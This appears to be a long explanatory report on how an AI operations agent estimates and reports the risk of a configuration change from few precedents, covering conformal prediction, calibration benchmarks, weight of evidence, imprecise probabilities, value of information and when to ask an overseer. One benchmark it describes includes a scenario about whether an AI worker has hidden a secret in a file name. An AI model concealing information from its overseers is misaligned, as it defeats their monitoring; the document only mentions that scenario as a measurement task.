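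Another option is to merge groups with similar errors and calibrate each cluster as a whole. *pintervals* (2026) describes a software package for prediction intervals that includes this method, called clustered conformal prediction. The coverage guarantee then applies to the cluster, and coverage for a single group is close to the guaranteed level only if errors are distributed alike across the cluster's members. Three precedents are too few to show which cluster a service belongs in.

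A method from August 2026 comes closer to the agent's problem because it combines a few cases from the target group with records from other groups. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method that predicts the first case in a new group but can't use any cases from that group. The new method picks another group at random and treats the target group as if it will eventually have as many cases. The precedents are the first of those cases, and the method assumes that the errors on the missing cases could be infinitely large. As precedents accumulate, the missing share shrinks and the prediction intervals usually narrow.

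They tested the method on the annual incomes of recent immigrants in 212 areas of California, using 20 areas to help predict incomes in another. The target was 90% coverage:

| Earlier cases from the target area | Average width of the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $523,195 | 98.3% |
| 5 | $315,773 | 97.0% |
| 10 | $247,714 | 96.3% |
| 15 | $200,557 | 95.0% |
| 20 | $174,906 | 93.8% |

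Calibrating on the target area alone, with half of its cases reserved for training, gave infinitely wide intervals until there were 20 cases. At that point the average width was $211,223. Pooling was clearly better, and even five local cases helped a lot. But an interval $175,000 wide is still a vague prediction of someone's income.

The method uses half of the local cases to move the prediction towards the area's own average. The weight on that average is n/(n + k), where n is the number of local cases used and k is the number of other groups that trained the general model. Unlike in the credibility formula, k doesn't depend on how much the groups differ. Mallick and colleagues call the weighting a heuristic and report that the best choice depends on how informative the local and general predictors are.

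The proof assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its outcomes, which would be false for a company that avoids changing its fragile services. The guarantee is also an average over the groups that might have been the target, so coverage for one unusual service could be well below 90%.

### Testing against known probabilities

An overseer can't learn the true probability of a single real case from its outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore uses invented worlds in which that probability can be calculated. It covers whether reviewers accept a paper, whether a company defaults on its debt, and whether an AI worker has hidden a secret in a file name.

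Each world has a fixed rule that turns a set of facts into an outcome. The model is given a memo containing only some of the facts. It isn't given the rule, but it may be given example memos with their outcomes. The true probability of an outcome is the share of the possible sets of facts fitting the memo that lead to that outcome, with each set weighted by its probability. For one credit memo, for example, the true probability of default is 12.3%.

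The benchmark scores models by their KL divergence from the true probabilities. This is the extra *log loss* a model incurs by stating its own probability instead of the true one. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A model that states the true probabilities scores zero. Of 16 models that each saw 25 examples, GPT-5.6 Terra did best in the peer review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in the other two.

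Dai and colleagues tested two of the models with 0, 10, 25 and 50 examples. Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability directly instead of writing text, and GPT-5.6 Luna is an ordinary language model. On peer review, Jev's score improved from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while Luna's worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. Both improved on credit risk. In the hidden-secret world, Jev's score hardly changed and Luna did best with no examples. The effect of examples on Luna also varied a lot between repetitions of the test.

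With 50 examples, Luna's peer-review score was worse than the score of about 0.36 that a forecaster would get by stating the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% every time. Luna could have estimated that rate from its examples, about 12 of which would have been acceptances. It had started out better than this simple rule, so more evidence doesn't necessarily make a model's probabilities more accurate.

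The examples came from the whole population, however, so the benchmark doesn't measure how models weigh a base rate against precedents from one group. To measure that, a test could give the model the 4% base rate and a service's record, and vary the record's length.

An overseer can also use known probabilities to check the calibration measures themselves. Dai and colleagues estimated the largest calibration error across about 50 overlapping groups, a measure of multicalibration. Even the true probabilities appeared to have some error at every sample size they tried, because the largest of many noisy gaps is never zero. An overseer who looks for the group where an agent is worst calibrated will therefore find some error even if the agent is perfectly calibrated, and needs to compare that error with what chance alone would produce.

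### Correcting a model's probabilities

If an agent's errors follow a pattern, its developers can correct them. Suppose an agent in world A uses world B's credibility weight. It states 1.4% after no outages in three changes and 22.9% after one, when it should state 3.5% and 7.4%. On the log-odds scale, a straight line fixes both:

corrected log-odds = −2.2 + 0.26 × stated log-odds

The case of two outages in three changes was not used to fit the line. For this case, the correction lowers the agent's estimate from 44.3% to about 9%, while the right answer is 11.2%.

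Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, fits a correction of this kind for more than two outcomes. It starts from the probabilities a model gives to complete phrases, not from a number the model writes. In one example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, these become 20% and 40%. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so the method adds their probabilities and gets 60% each time. It then fits the correction on cases where the correct posterior, called the reference posterior, is known.

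Dixon tested the method on GPT-4.1-mini and an older small GPT model. Each model judged 520 simulated scenarios with three possible states and an exactly known posterior. Dixon used 240 scenarios for the correction and another 100 to calibrate conformal prediction sets. On 100 held-out scenarios, the 90% sets contained the true posterior 94% of the time for one model and 90% for the other. With 100 test cases, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so both results are consistent with the 90% target.

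The correction mattered because the raw phrase probabilities were a poor guide to uncertainty. Their spread had almost no correlation with the spread of the true posterior. After correction, the correlation was 0.74. Asking the model again would have helped very little, since variation between repeated answers accounted for less than 2% of the squared error. Ordinary paraphrases of the prompt kept the estimate within a preset margin in at least 94% of cases, but moving the evidence ahead of the definitions lowered this to 71% for one model and 81% for the other.

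An operations agent has no reference posteriors for real services. Its developers could fit the correction on simulated services with known outage rates, but the correction would carry over only if real services varied in a similar way. They could also fit it to actual outcomes, but that would take many more cases because each outcome is only a yes or a no.

A companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), examines when such a correction is possible. If two cases with different correct posteriors produce the same model output, no amount of calibration data can tell them apart. When the outputs differ only slightly, the correction magnifies small measurement errors.

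An agent that states only the frequency in its precedents has this problem. It gives 33% both for a service with one outage in three changes and for one with ten in 30, but the correct estimates in world A are 7.4% and 20.6%. A correction based only on the stated probability would give both services the same number, so the correction also needs the number of precedents as an input.

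## How to report that an estimate rests on little evidence

In world A, the agent estimates a 7.4% risk for the service with one outage in three changes. It would estimate the same risk for a service with 191 outages in 2,577 changes. The prior adds 23 imagined changes to each record, so the first estimate rests on the equivalent of 26 changes and the second on 2,600.

| | 26 cases | 2,600 cases |
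|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Standard deviation of the true rate | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 90% range for the true rate | 1% to 17% | 6.6% to 8.2% |
| Estimate after one more outage | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| Estimate after one more uneventful change | 7.1% | 7.4% |

An overseer who sees only "7.4%" can't tell which column applies, so they don't know how far to adjust the estimate when they know something the agent doesn't. Suppose they remember another change, made before the log began, that also caused an outage. That should raise the estimate to 10.8% for the service with the short record and leave it at 7.4% for the other.

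### Weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 about the *weight* of an argument, which Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* describes as the amount of relevant evidence behind it. Weight is separate from the probability that the argument supports. Keynes observes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but puts the conclusion on a firmer footing either way.

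One more change to the service would increase the evidence from 26 cases to 27, whether or not it caused an outage. An outage would raise the estimate, and an uneventful change would lower it.

The standard deviation doesn't measure weight in this sense. After another outage it would rise from 5.0 to 5.9 points, even though the agent would have more evidence. The estimate would move closer to 50%, where the standard deviation is larger for the same number of cases, and one extra case isn't enough to offset that.

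The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the weight of evidence, which is how much of it there is, from its balance, which is how strongly it favours one answer over another. Suppose we have watched one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, and have never seen a second coin tossed. We would probably give each a 50% chance of landing heads next time. Our evidence favours neither heads nor tails for either coin, but only the first coin's 50% has any weight behind it.

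The effective sample size is a convenient measure of how much evidence supports an outage rate, but the agent should also say where the cases come from. Only three of the 26 are real changes to this service, and the other 23 come from an assumption about how similar services are. An agent that set the credibility constant to 2,300 by mistake would report a risk of 4.0% and the equivalent of 2,303 cases. The estimate would look very well supported, but only three of those cases would be real changes to this service, and the rest would come from the mistake.

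### Responsiveness

An agent can express the same information by stating how far one more observation would move the estimate. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a probability *resilient* if new evidence changes it little. Suppose we treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely before seeing any tosses. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, another head raises it only from 50% to 50.5%.

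For a beta distribution worth m cases with mean p, the two possible movements are

- after an outage, up by (1 − p)/(m + 1)
- after an uneventful change, down by p/(m + 1)

In world A, with 26 cases, the estimate rises by 3.4 percentage points after an outage and falls by 0.3 after an uneventful change. The agent should report both figures, because the larger movement is less likely. The two movements cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. This must be true for any consistent forecaster, because an agent that expected the next change to raise its estimate on average should already have raised it.

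These figures are easier to understand than an effective sample size, and they contain the same information. An overseer who reads that one more outage would raise the estimate from 7.4% to 10.8% can divide 92.6 by 3.4 to get m + 1, which is 27.

How much new evidence would change an estimate also depends on the agent's assumptions. The agent with the credibility constant of 2,300 would report that another outage would hardly change its estimate, and it would be correct about its own calculation.

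### Ranges and sets of probabilities

The 90% range in world A runs from 1% to 17%. If the agent's assumptions are correct, 90% of services with this record have true rates in that range. The range describes the service's rate, whereas a conformal interval would cover the outcome of the next change. An overseer could easily misread the range as meaning that the agent can't choose between 1% and 17%, so the agent should state its estimate as well.

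Some philosophers and statisticians go further and reject the single estimate when evidence is scarce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief, Keynes denied that we can put a number on every probability. The theory of *imprecise probabilities* represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. The encyclopedia compares this set to a committee whose members each have their own prior and update it by Bayes' rule. The person reports the lowest and highest probabilities on the committee.

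Walley (1996) proposed a model of this kind for cases with no prior information, such as predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag of unknown contents. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains how it works. For yes-or-no outcomes, the committee includes every beta prior with the same effective sample size s, whatever its mean. After x outages in n changes, the probability of another outage lies between

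x/(n + s) and (x + s)/(n + s)

Bernard recommends an s of 1 or 2. With s = 2, one outage in three changes gives a range of 20% to 60%, and with s = 1 it gives 25% to 50%. The range is 0% to 100% before any changes, and half as wide once the number of changes reaches s.

The credibility formula gives these limits when k equals s and the base rate is set first to 0% and then to 100%. The model therefore doesn't use the known base rate of 4%, and world A's estimate of 7.4% falls well below the model's lower limit. Walley's model is meant for situations where nobody knows the base rate, and an agent that used it here would discard the most reliable fact it has.

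Bernard also describes an earlier version by Walley that suits the agent better because it limits both the mean and the effective sample size of the priors. Suppose the agent is sure only that the base rate lies between 3% and 5%, and that k lies between the values for worlds A and B. The estimates then run from 6.5% to 23.2%. Nearly all of that range comes from not knowing how much services differ, so the agent would learn more by investigating those differences than by refining the base rate.

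The size of the committee is also a judgement. If it includes priors of unlimited strength, the range stays at 0% to 100% however many changes the agent sees, because some priors will always be strong enough to barely move. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* attributes an objection of this kind, known as inertia, to the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder. Fixing s at 2 avoids the problem for outage rates, but the evidence doesn't determine that value.

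A range is most appealing when there is no obvious population to start from. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. We have no statistics on such bags, and any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. With s = 2, Walley's model gives a range of 40% to 80%. But little evidence doesn't always require a range. Elga points out that we know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet 50% is clearly about right.

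### The argument that one probability is enough

Elga nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. The argument uses two bets on the same event, such as rain tomorrow, offered one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who accepts both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, so it makes no sense to refuse both. A person with a single probability of rain will always accept at least one, because bet A is favourable when that probability is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%. But suppose someone's probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so many proposed decision rules would allow the person to refuse bet A and then bet B.

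Always betting as if the probability were the midpoint, here 45%, avoids this result. Elga objects that evidence too vague to fix an exact probability shouldn't fix an exact betting price either.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also rejects Elga's conclusion.

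Standard decision theory supports a related objection to reporting anything beyond the estimate, because expected utility is the same whether a probability is known exactly or is an average over uncertain values. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge this in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018). If an outage costs $10,000, a 7.4% risk means an expected loss of $740, whether the estimate rests on 26 cases or 2,600.

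Many people don't choose this way. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". They choose the bet with known odds both times, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite.

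A defender of exact probabilities can say that these already distinguish strong evidence from weak, since strongly supported probabilities are more resilient, meaning that new evidence changes them less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resilience describes the difference but can't justify preferring the bet with known odds. A rule that rewarded resilience would depart from standard decision theory as much as imprecise probabilities do. Whether the preference needs justifying is disputed, and Friedman and Zeckhauser note that most decision theorists consider it misguided.

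An agent can write a good report without settling this dispute. Even a strict Bayesian who would act on 7.4% alone has a distribution over the service's true rate, and needs it to learn from the next outage. An overseer who may have further information needs it for the same reason. The decision-theoretic objection is sound when someone must choose immediately between fixed options with no further information, but it isn't a reason for the agent to send its overseer only one number.

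### How analysts grade their confidence

US intelligence analysts report confidence separately from probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser reproduce guidelines from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, which tell analysts to express probability in set phrases that correspond to percentages. Analysts also state a confidence level, such as low, moderate or high. This level depends on factors including the quality and quantity of information, gaps in knowledge and the potential for deception.

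Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that one scale can't represent so many factors. Both agencies count sources, for example, but one decisive source can be enough. Readers can also mistake confidence for probability. In 2002, US intelligence judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Analysts could have meant that this was 90% likely, or that it was only 60% likely but they mostly agreed on that figure.

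They propose replacing the single level with three separate ones:

**Reliability of the evidence** is how far a judgement rests on evidence about the case instead of on prior assumptions. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring it by comparing the judgement with the one you would reach if you started by treating every possibility as equally likely. One outage in three changes gives an estimate of 40% from that starting point and 7.4% from world A's prior, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. For the service with 2,577 changes, both starting points give 7.4%, so the prior hardly matters.

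**Range of reasonable opinion** is how far informed people could differ. Climate scientists often have detailed simulations but reach different conclusions because they use different models or data. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, therefore asks its authors to grade the quality of the evidence and the extent of expert agreement separately. An operations agent can face similar disagreement over which population to use. In world B, sorting changes by service gave an estimate of 22.9%, while sorting them by kind gave about 1% for a memory-limit change. Reporting only the 22.9% and its range would leave out this disagreement, because the range is calculated as if sorting by service were right.

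**Responsiveness to new information** is how much analysts expect their judgement to change if they keep investigating. It depends both on how much another observation would change their estimate and on what they can find out with the time and resources they have. In autumn 2010, analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and President Obama asked for other ways to collect information about it. By spring 2011 they had no feasible ways left. Their evidence was still circumstantial and they disagreed about the probability, but they were no longer likely to learn much by waiting. An agent should state both how another observation would change its estimate and whether it has any way to get one.

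The agent's reports would still need checking against outcomes, because experience alone doesn't make people good at judging their own uncertainty. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

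### What readers do with statements of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision-makers would use the three kinds of confidence. They gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and travel restrictions in response to a reported terrorist plot. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. The analysts also said whether they had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed among themselves, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The experimenters randomly varied each of these statements.

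Higher probability, less disagreement and lower responsiveness each made participants more willing to act. More reliable evidence seemed to have a similar effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness mattered most when participants judged whether to wait for more information. The table shows their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that decision-makers should gather more information first:

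| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants were clearly less inclined to wait only when the analysts agreed and expected to learn little more. Disagreement made them want to wait even when the analysts thought further investigation was unlikely to change their assessment. This may be sensible if people suspect that analysts who disagree have missed something. An agent that reports disagreement could therefore delay a decision even when there is nothing more to find out.

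In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three ways on five-point scales. They gave the same rating on all three scales for only 17% of forecasts, and their ratings differed by at least three points for 25%. The differences followed a pattern. On whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, for example, people tended to say that there was plenty of reliable evidence and that they were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

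The experiments suggest that people can tell the three kinds of confidence apart without training. They don't show that the extra information leads to better decisions, because the scenarios had no correct answers. The judgements were also all made by humans, and people may respond differently to an AI agent's.

Telling users that an AI system is unsure may not make them rely on it less. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues review studies in which users became less confident when a system expressed a prediction as less certain, but relied on the prediction just as much. They explain this as a form of base-rate neglect, in which people judge how good the evidence is when they should be judging how likely the outcome is. Weak evidence then makes them less sure of their answer but doesn't move it towards the base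 rate.

Suppose a tool flags 80% of the changes that will cause an outage and 10% of those that won't. With a base rate of 4%, Bayes' rule gives the risk for a flagged change:

(0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.96) = 25%

A reader who neglects the base rate may think the risk is 80%. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that asks users for their own probability first, then shows the system's suggestion and its reliability, and finally calculates the combined probability. A slider lets users see how the result depends on their starting estimate. The proposal includes a prototype, but it isn't evidence that such an interface works.

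Repeated advice can also change what people think before they see the next piece of advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They told participants that colds were the most common of all diseases and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants answered, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Each participant did this 60 times with a system trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 times with one trained mostly on dengue cases. Half of each system's advice was correct.

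The odds that participants chose dengue over a cold fell by about a fifth after advice from the balanced system and rose by more than half after advice from the dengue-heavy system. As the trials with the dengue-heavy system went on, participants also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice.

Many participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong with this system, but they distrusted it too broadly. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced system.

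The study is small, and following the stated disease frequencies would not always have helped participants, because the balanced condition spread its cases evenly over the three diseases. But the danger is relevant to agents, because if an agent's search tool over-represents failed changes, its overseers could gradually come to expect outages, or stop listening to the agent even when it is right.

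Sometimes the reader is another AI model. In the urn game by Arnold and colleagues, a general warning that reports weren't always accurate made a GPT-5.6 model ignore far more of them. Writing "Treat this estimate with caution" in an agent's report could have a similar effect. The agent could instead write "One more outage would raise this estimate to 10.8%", so that the reader can judge how cautious to be.

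### A sample report

An agent in world A could send its overseer the following report. The report begins with the combined estimate, because a reader who first sees that one of three changes failed may give too little weight to the base rate.

| Item | What the agent reports |
|---|---|
| Estimate | About 7 in 100 changes with a record like this cause an outage (7.4%). |
| Population and base rate | Across changes to all services, 4% cause an outage. |
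| Precedents | This service has had three earlier changes, and one caused an outage. |
| How the agent found them | It read the service's complete change log, including uneventful changes. |
| Weight on the precedents | 12%. Services have similar outage rates (standard deviation of 4 points), so the base rate counts as 23 cases against three precedents. |
| Range | The service's true rate has a 90% chance of lying between 1% and 17%, if the figures for the population are right. |
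| Responsiveness | Another outage would raise the estimate to 10.8%. Another uneventful change would lower it to 7.1%. |

The agent includes a line on how it found the precedents because no weight or range can correct for a search that favours failures. If it found them in incident tickets, it should say so and warn that the estimate is probably too high. It should also mention any other reasonable choice of population that would give a very different answer.

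The facts about the service are the same in world B, but the rest of the report changes. The table also shows an agent that doesn't know which world it is in and considered the two equally likely before seeing the service's record:

| | World A | World B | World unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the precedents | 12% | 64% | No single weight |
| Estimate | 7.4% | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| 90% range for the true rate | 1% to 17% | 2% to 58% | 1% to 42% |
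| Estimate after another outage | 10.8% | 36.5% | 26.4% |
| Estimate after another uneventful change | 7.1% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, another outage would more than double its estimate, because the outage would also make world B more likely. The agent should report that its 12.5% is an average of 7.4% and 22.9%, weighted about two to one toward 7.4%, and that the difference between them depends on how much the company's services vary. An overseer who has worked with those services for years may know how much they vary better than the agent.

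## When an agent should act, gather evidence or ask

Suppose the planned configuration change is worth 10 to the company and an outage would cost 100. If the probability of an outage is p, the expected value of applying the change is 10 − 100p. This is positive only when p is below 10%, so that is when the agent should apply the change.

| | Estimate | Expected value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
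| World A | 7.4% | +2.6 | Apply the change |
| World B | 22.9% | −12.9 | Leave it |
| World unknown | 12.5% | −2.5 | Leave it |

An agent that doesn't know whether it is in world A or world B should hold off, even though A is twice as likely, because acting in B loses about five times as much as acting in A gains.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If the agent could undo the change quickly, so that an outage meant a loss of only 40, the threshold would be 25% and acting would be worthwhile even in world B.

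### Why thin evidence doesn't matter for a single choice

A risk of 7.4% justifies acting whether the estimate rests on the equivalent of 26 changes or 2,600, because the expected value depends only on the estimate.

An agent doesn't need to demand a lower risk because the record is short. The credibility formula already allows for the short record by moving the precedents' 33% most of the way to the base rate. An agent that added a safety margin for the same reason would count the weakness of the evidence twice, and would give up 2.6 on average each time it refused a change with a 7.4% risk.

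This argument assumes that the agent faces one choice, can't learn anything more before making it, and works for an overseer who has no further information and cares only about expected value. Thin evidence can matter when any of these assumptions is false.

### What more evidence is worth

An agent that can gather evidence first should compare its cost with its *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to papers from 1956 and 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for a question to a user as

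expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

The agent subtracts the cost of asking and asks only if the result is positive.

Suppose the agent is in world A and can run one trial on a copy of the service, where an outage does no harm. The trial is a separate change that is as risky as the planned one. It has a 7.4% chance of causing an outage. If it does, the agent's estimate of the risk rises to 10.8%, and the agent leaves the live service alone instead of making a change that would lose 0.8 on average. If the trial goes well, the agent acts as it would have without the trial. The trial is therefore worth 0.074 × 0.8, or about 0.06.

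If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, one trial has no value because the agent would hold off whatever the result. An outage would raise its estimate from 12.5% to 26.4%, and a clean result would lower it only to 10.6%.

Learning whether the company's services vary would be worth much more, about 1.7 (0.666 × 2.6). There is a two-in-three chance that the agent would learn it is in world A, where acting gains 2.6. If it learns it is in world B, it holds off as before.

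| What the agent could learn | Value in world A | Value if the world is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The result of one harmless trial | 0.06 | 0 |
| The results of two harmless trials | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Whether services are alike | 0 (already known) | 1.7 |
| This service's exact true rate | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The most useful question for the overseer may therefore be about the population, such as "Do some of our services break much more often than others?" Nobody can state the service's exact rate, but an experienced engineer may well know whether services differ. An answer that is right 80% of the time is still worth about 0.5, but an answer that is right less than about 71% of the time is worth nothing. An agent with access to the change logs of other services should check those first, because 70 to 90 short records would usually settle the question without interrupting anyone.

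Rehearsing the planned change on a copy of the service could be worth more than anything in the table. If the change would break the copy in exactly the cases where it would break the live service, the rehearsal would be worth 6.6 in world A and 8.7 if the world is unknown. It would predict the outcome of this change, while the other evidence only improves the estimate of the service's rate.

The trials also show that reducing uncertainty doesn't always improve a decision. One trial would change the agent's estimate, but no possible result would change what the agent does. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared an assistant that chooses questions for their effect on the final result with one that chooses those that most reduce its uncertainty. They also tested a third that asks until its uncertainty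 is low enough. When answering ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, the second and third assistants came close to the first in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that free information can't make a decision worse on average, as long as it doesn't change the available actions or their payoffs. The agent can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done without it.

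However, an agent that looks only one step ahead can miss useful evidence. When the world is unknown, one trial has no value on its own, but two clean trials would bring the estimate down to 9.3%, below the threshold. An agent that valued each trial separately would never run the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method.

### When choices repeat

Applying a change also produces evidence, which is useful if more changes will follow. Suppose the company plans eight changes to this service, all with the same stakes, and the agent estimates a 12.5% chance of an outage because it doesn't know which world it is in. A single change would lose 2.5 on average. But the agent could apply the changes one at a time and drop the rest if either of the first two causes an outage. If the first goes well, which has an 87.5% chance, the agent applies the second, which loses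 another 0.6 on average. Allowing for the chance that the second is never applied, the two together lose about 3.0 on average. The agent reaches the other six 78% of the time, and they add about 3.3 to the plan's expected value, so the whole plan is slightly better than doing nothing.

If the 12.5% rested on thousands of changes to this service, two clean results would barely change the estimate, and none of the eight changes would be worth the risk. Experimenting is therefore more attractive when the evidence is thin. Because these experiments risk real outages, the agent should get its overseer's approval for the whole plan instead of presenting the first change as safe.

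### When the overseer knows more

In world A, one unrecorded outage that the overseer remembers would push the estimate for the short record above the 10% threshold, but it would hardly move an estimate based on 2,600 cases. Asking about missing precedents is therefore more useful when the record is short.

Some questions are worth asking however long the record is, because the overseer may know that someone has rewritten the service since the last outage, or that an outage tonight would stop payroll. At a risk of 7.4%, the change stops being worthwhile once an outage costs more than about 135. An agent that isn't sure whether the cost is 100 or 200 may gain more from asking about it than from refining its estimate of the risk.

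### When the overseer dislikes ambiguity

People who prefer known odds to unknown ones, like those who bet on the red marbles in Ellsberg's urn, are *ambiguity-averse*. One way to act on this preference is to judge each option by the worst probability in a plausible range. In world A, the 90% range for the service's true rate is 1% to 17%. At 17%, applying the change would lose 7, so an overseer who followed this rule would refuse. With 2,600 cases, the range narrows to 6.6% to 8.2%, and the same overseer would accept.

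This caution can protect against mistakes in the agent's assumptions, since the 7.4% depends on how similar the services are. But an agent that is unsure how similar they are should include that uncertainty in the estimate, which is how 7.4% and 22.9% became 12.5%. The worst-case rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of range, because it would forbid more changes with a 99% range than with a 90% one.

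The losses from this rule add up when an agent applies it often. In world A, about 102 of every 1,000 services have this record. Refusing one change to each of them would give up about 267 in total, and good and bad luck would largely cancel out over that many changes.

Ambiguity aversion is different from a strong dislike of outages. An overseer who thinks an outage is worse than its direct cost can raise the 100, which lowers the threshold for both long and short records. The agent has no good reason of its own to be ambiguity-averse. If its overseer wants it to be more careful when there is little evidence, it should follow that instruction and tell the overseer what is lost by being more careful.

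### The cost of asking too often

A question takes up the overseer's time and delays the change. If that burden counts as 1 per question, the agent should ask whether services vary, for a net gain of 0.7, but it shouldn't ask someone to run a single trial. The burden also depends on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research showing that people's performance on a task depends on when they are interrupted, and that recovering from a badly timed interruption adds a measurable burden.

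A common alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. This ignores the stakes, so developers have to adjust the level for each task. Dong and colleagues compared such rules with calculating the value of information in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The calculation did at least as well as the best adjusted alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

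Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as the assistant did. The assistant also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked, but without the examples the two performed equally well.

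The same study found that asking is often unnecessary when users can easily correct a wrong answer. This is a reason for an operations agent to prefer small changes that are easy to undo. General reasoning ability didn't produce good judgement about when to ask. When GPT-5.4-mini used more reasoning effort, it generally asked fewer questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently.

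In both studies, language models played the users, who answered every question. Real overseers may get tired of questions, and neither study measured that.

### Whether models ask about the right facts

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents ask about facts that would change their decisions. They built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff, in which a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, although both sound equally important. An optimisation program calculated how much each fact mattered.

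The four models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, planned fairly well when they had all the facts from the start, with 5% to 28% of their first plans impossible to carry out. That share rose to 58% to 98% when they had to ask for the facts. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't.

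Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Some facts also mattered only in combination. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the other hidden facts were known.

The test was strict because the operator answered only questions about specific objects, while a real overseer might respond helpfully to "Is there anything else I should know?" But agents can't count on people to volunteer facts. In 79 sessions with human operators, 43% of replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it.

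### Whether search agents wait for enough evidence

An agent can also stop gathering evidence too early. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, examined 28,493 runs in which agents searched for answers to factual questions. A language model judged whether the evidence at each step was clear and sufficient. The table shows how often agents answered without ever finding such evidence, and how often they found it but never answered:

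| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence but didn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Base model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

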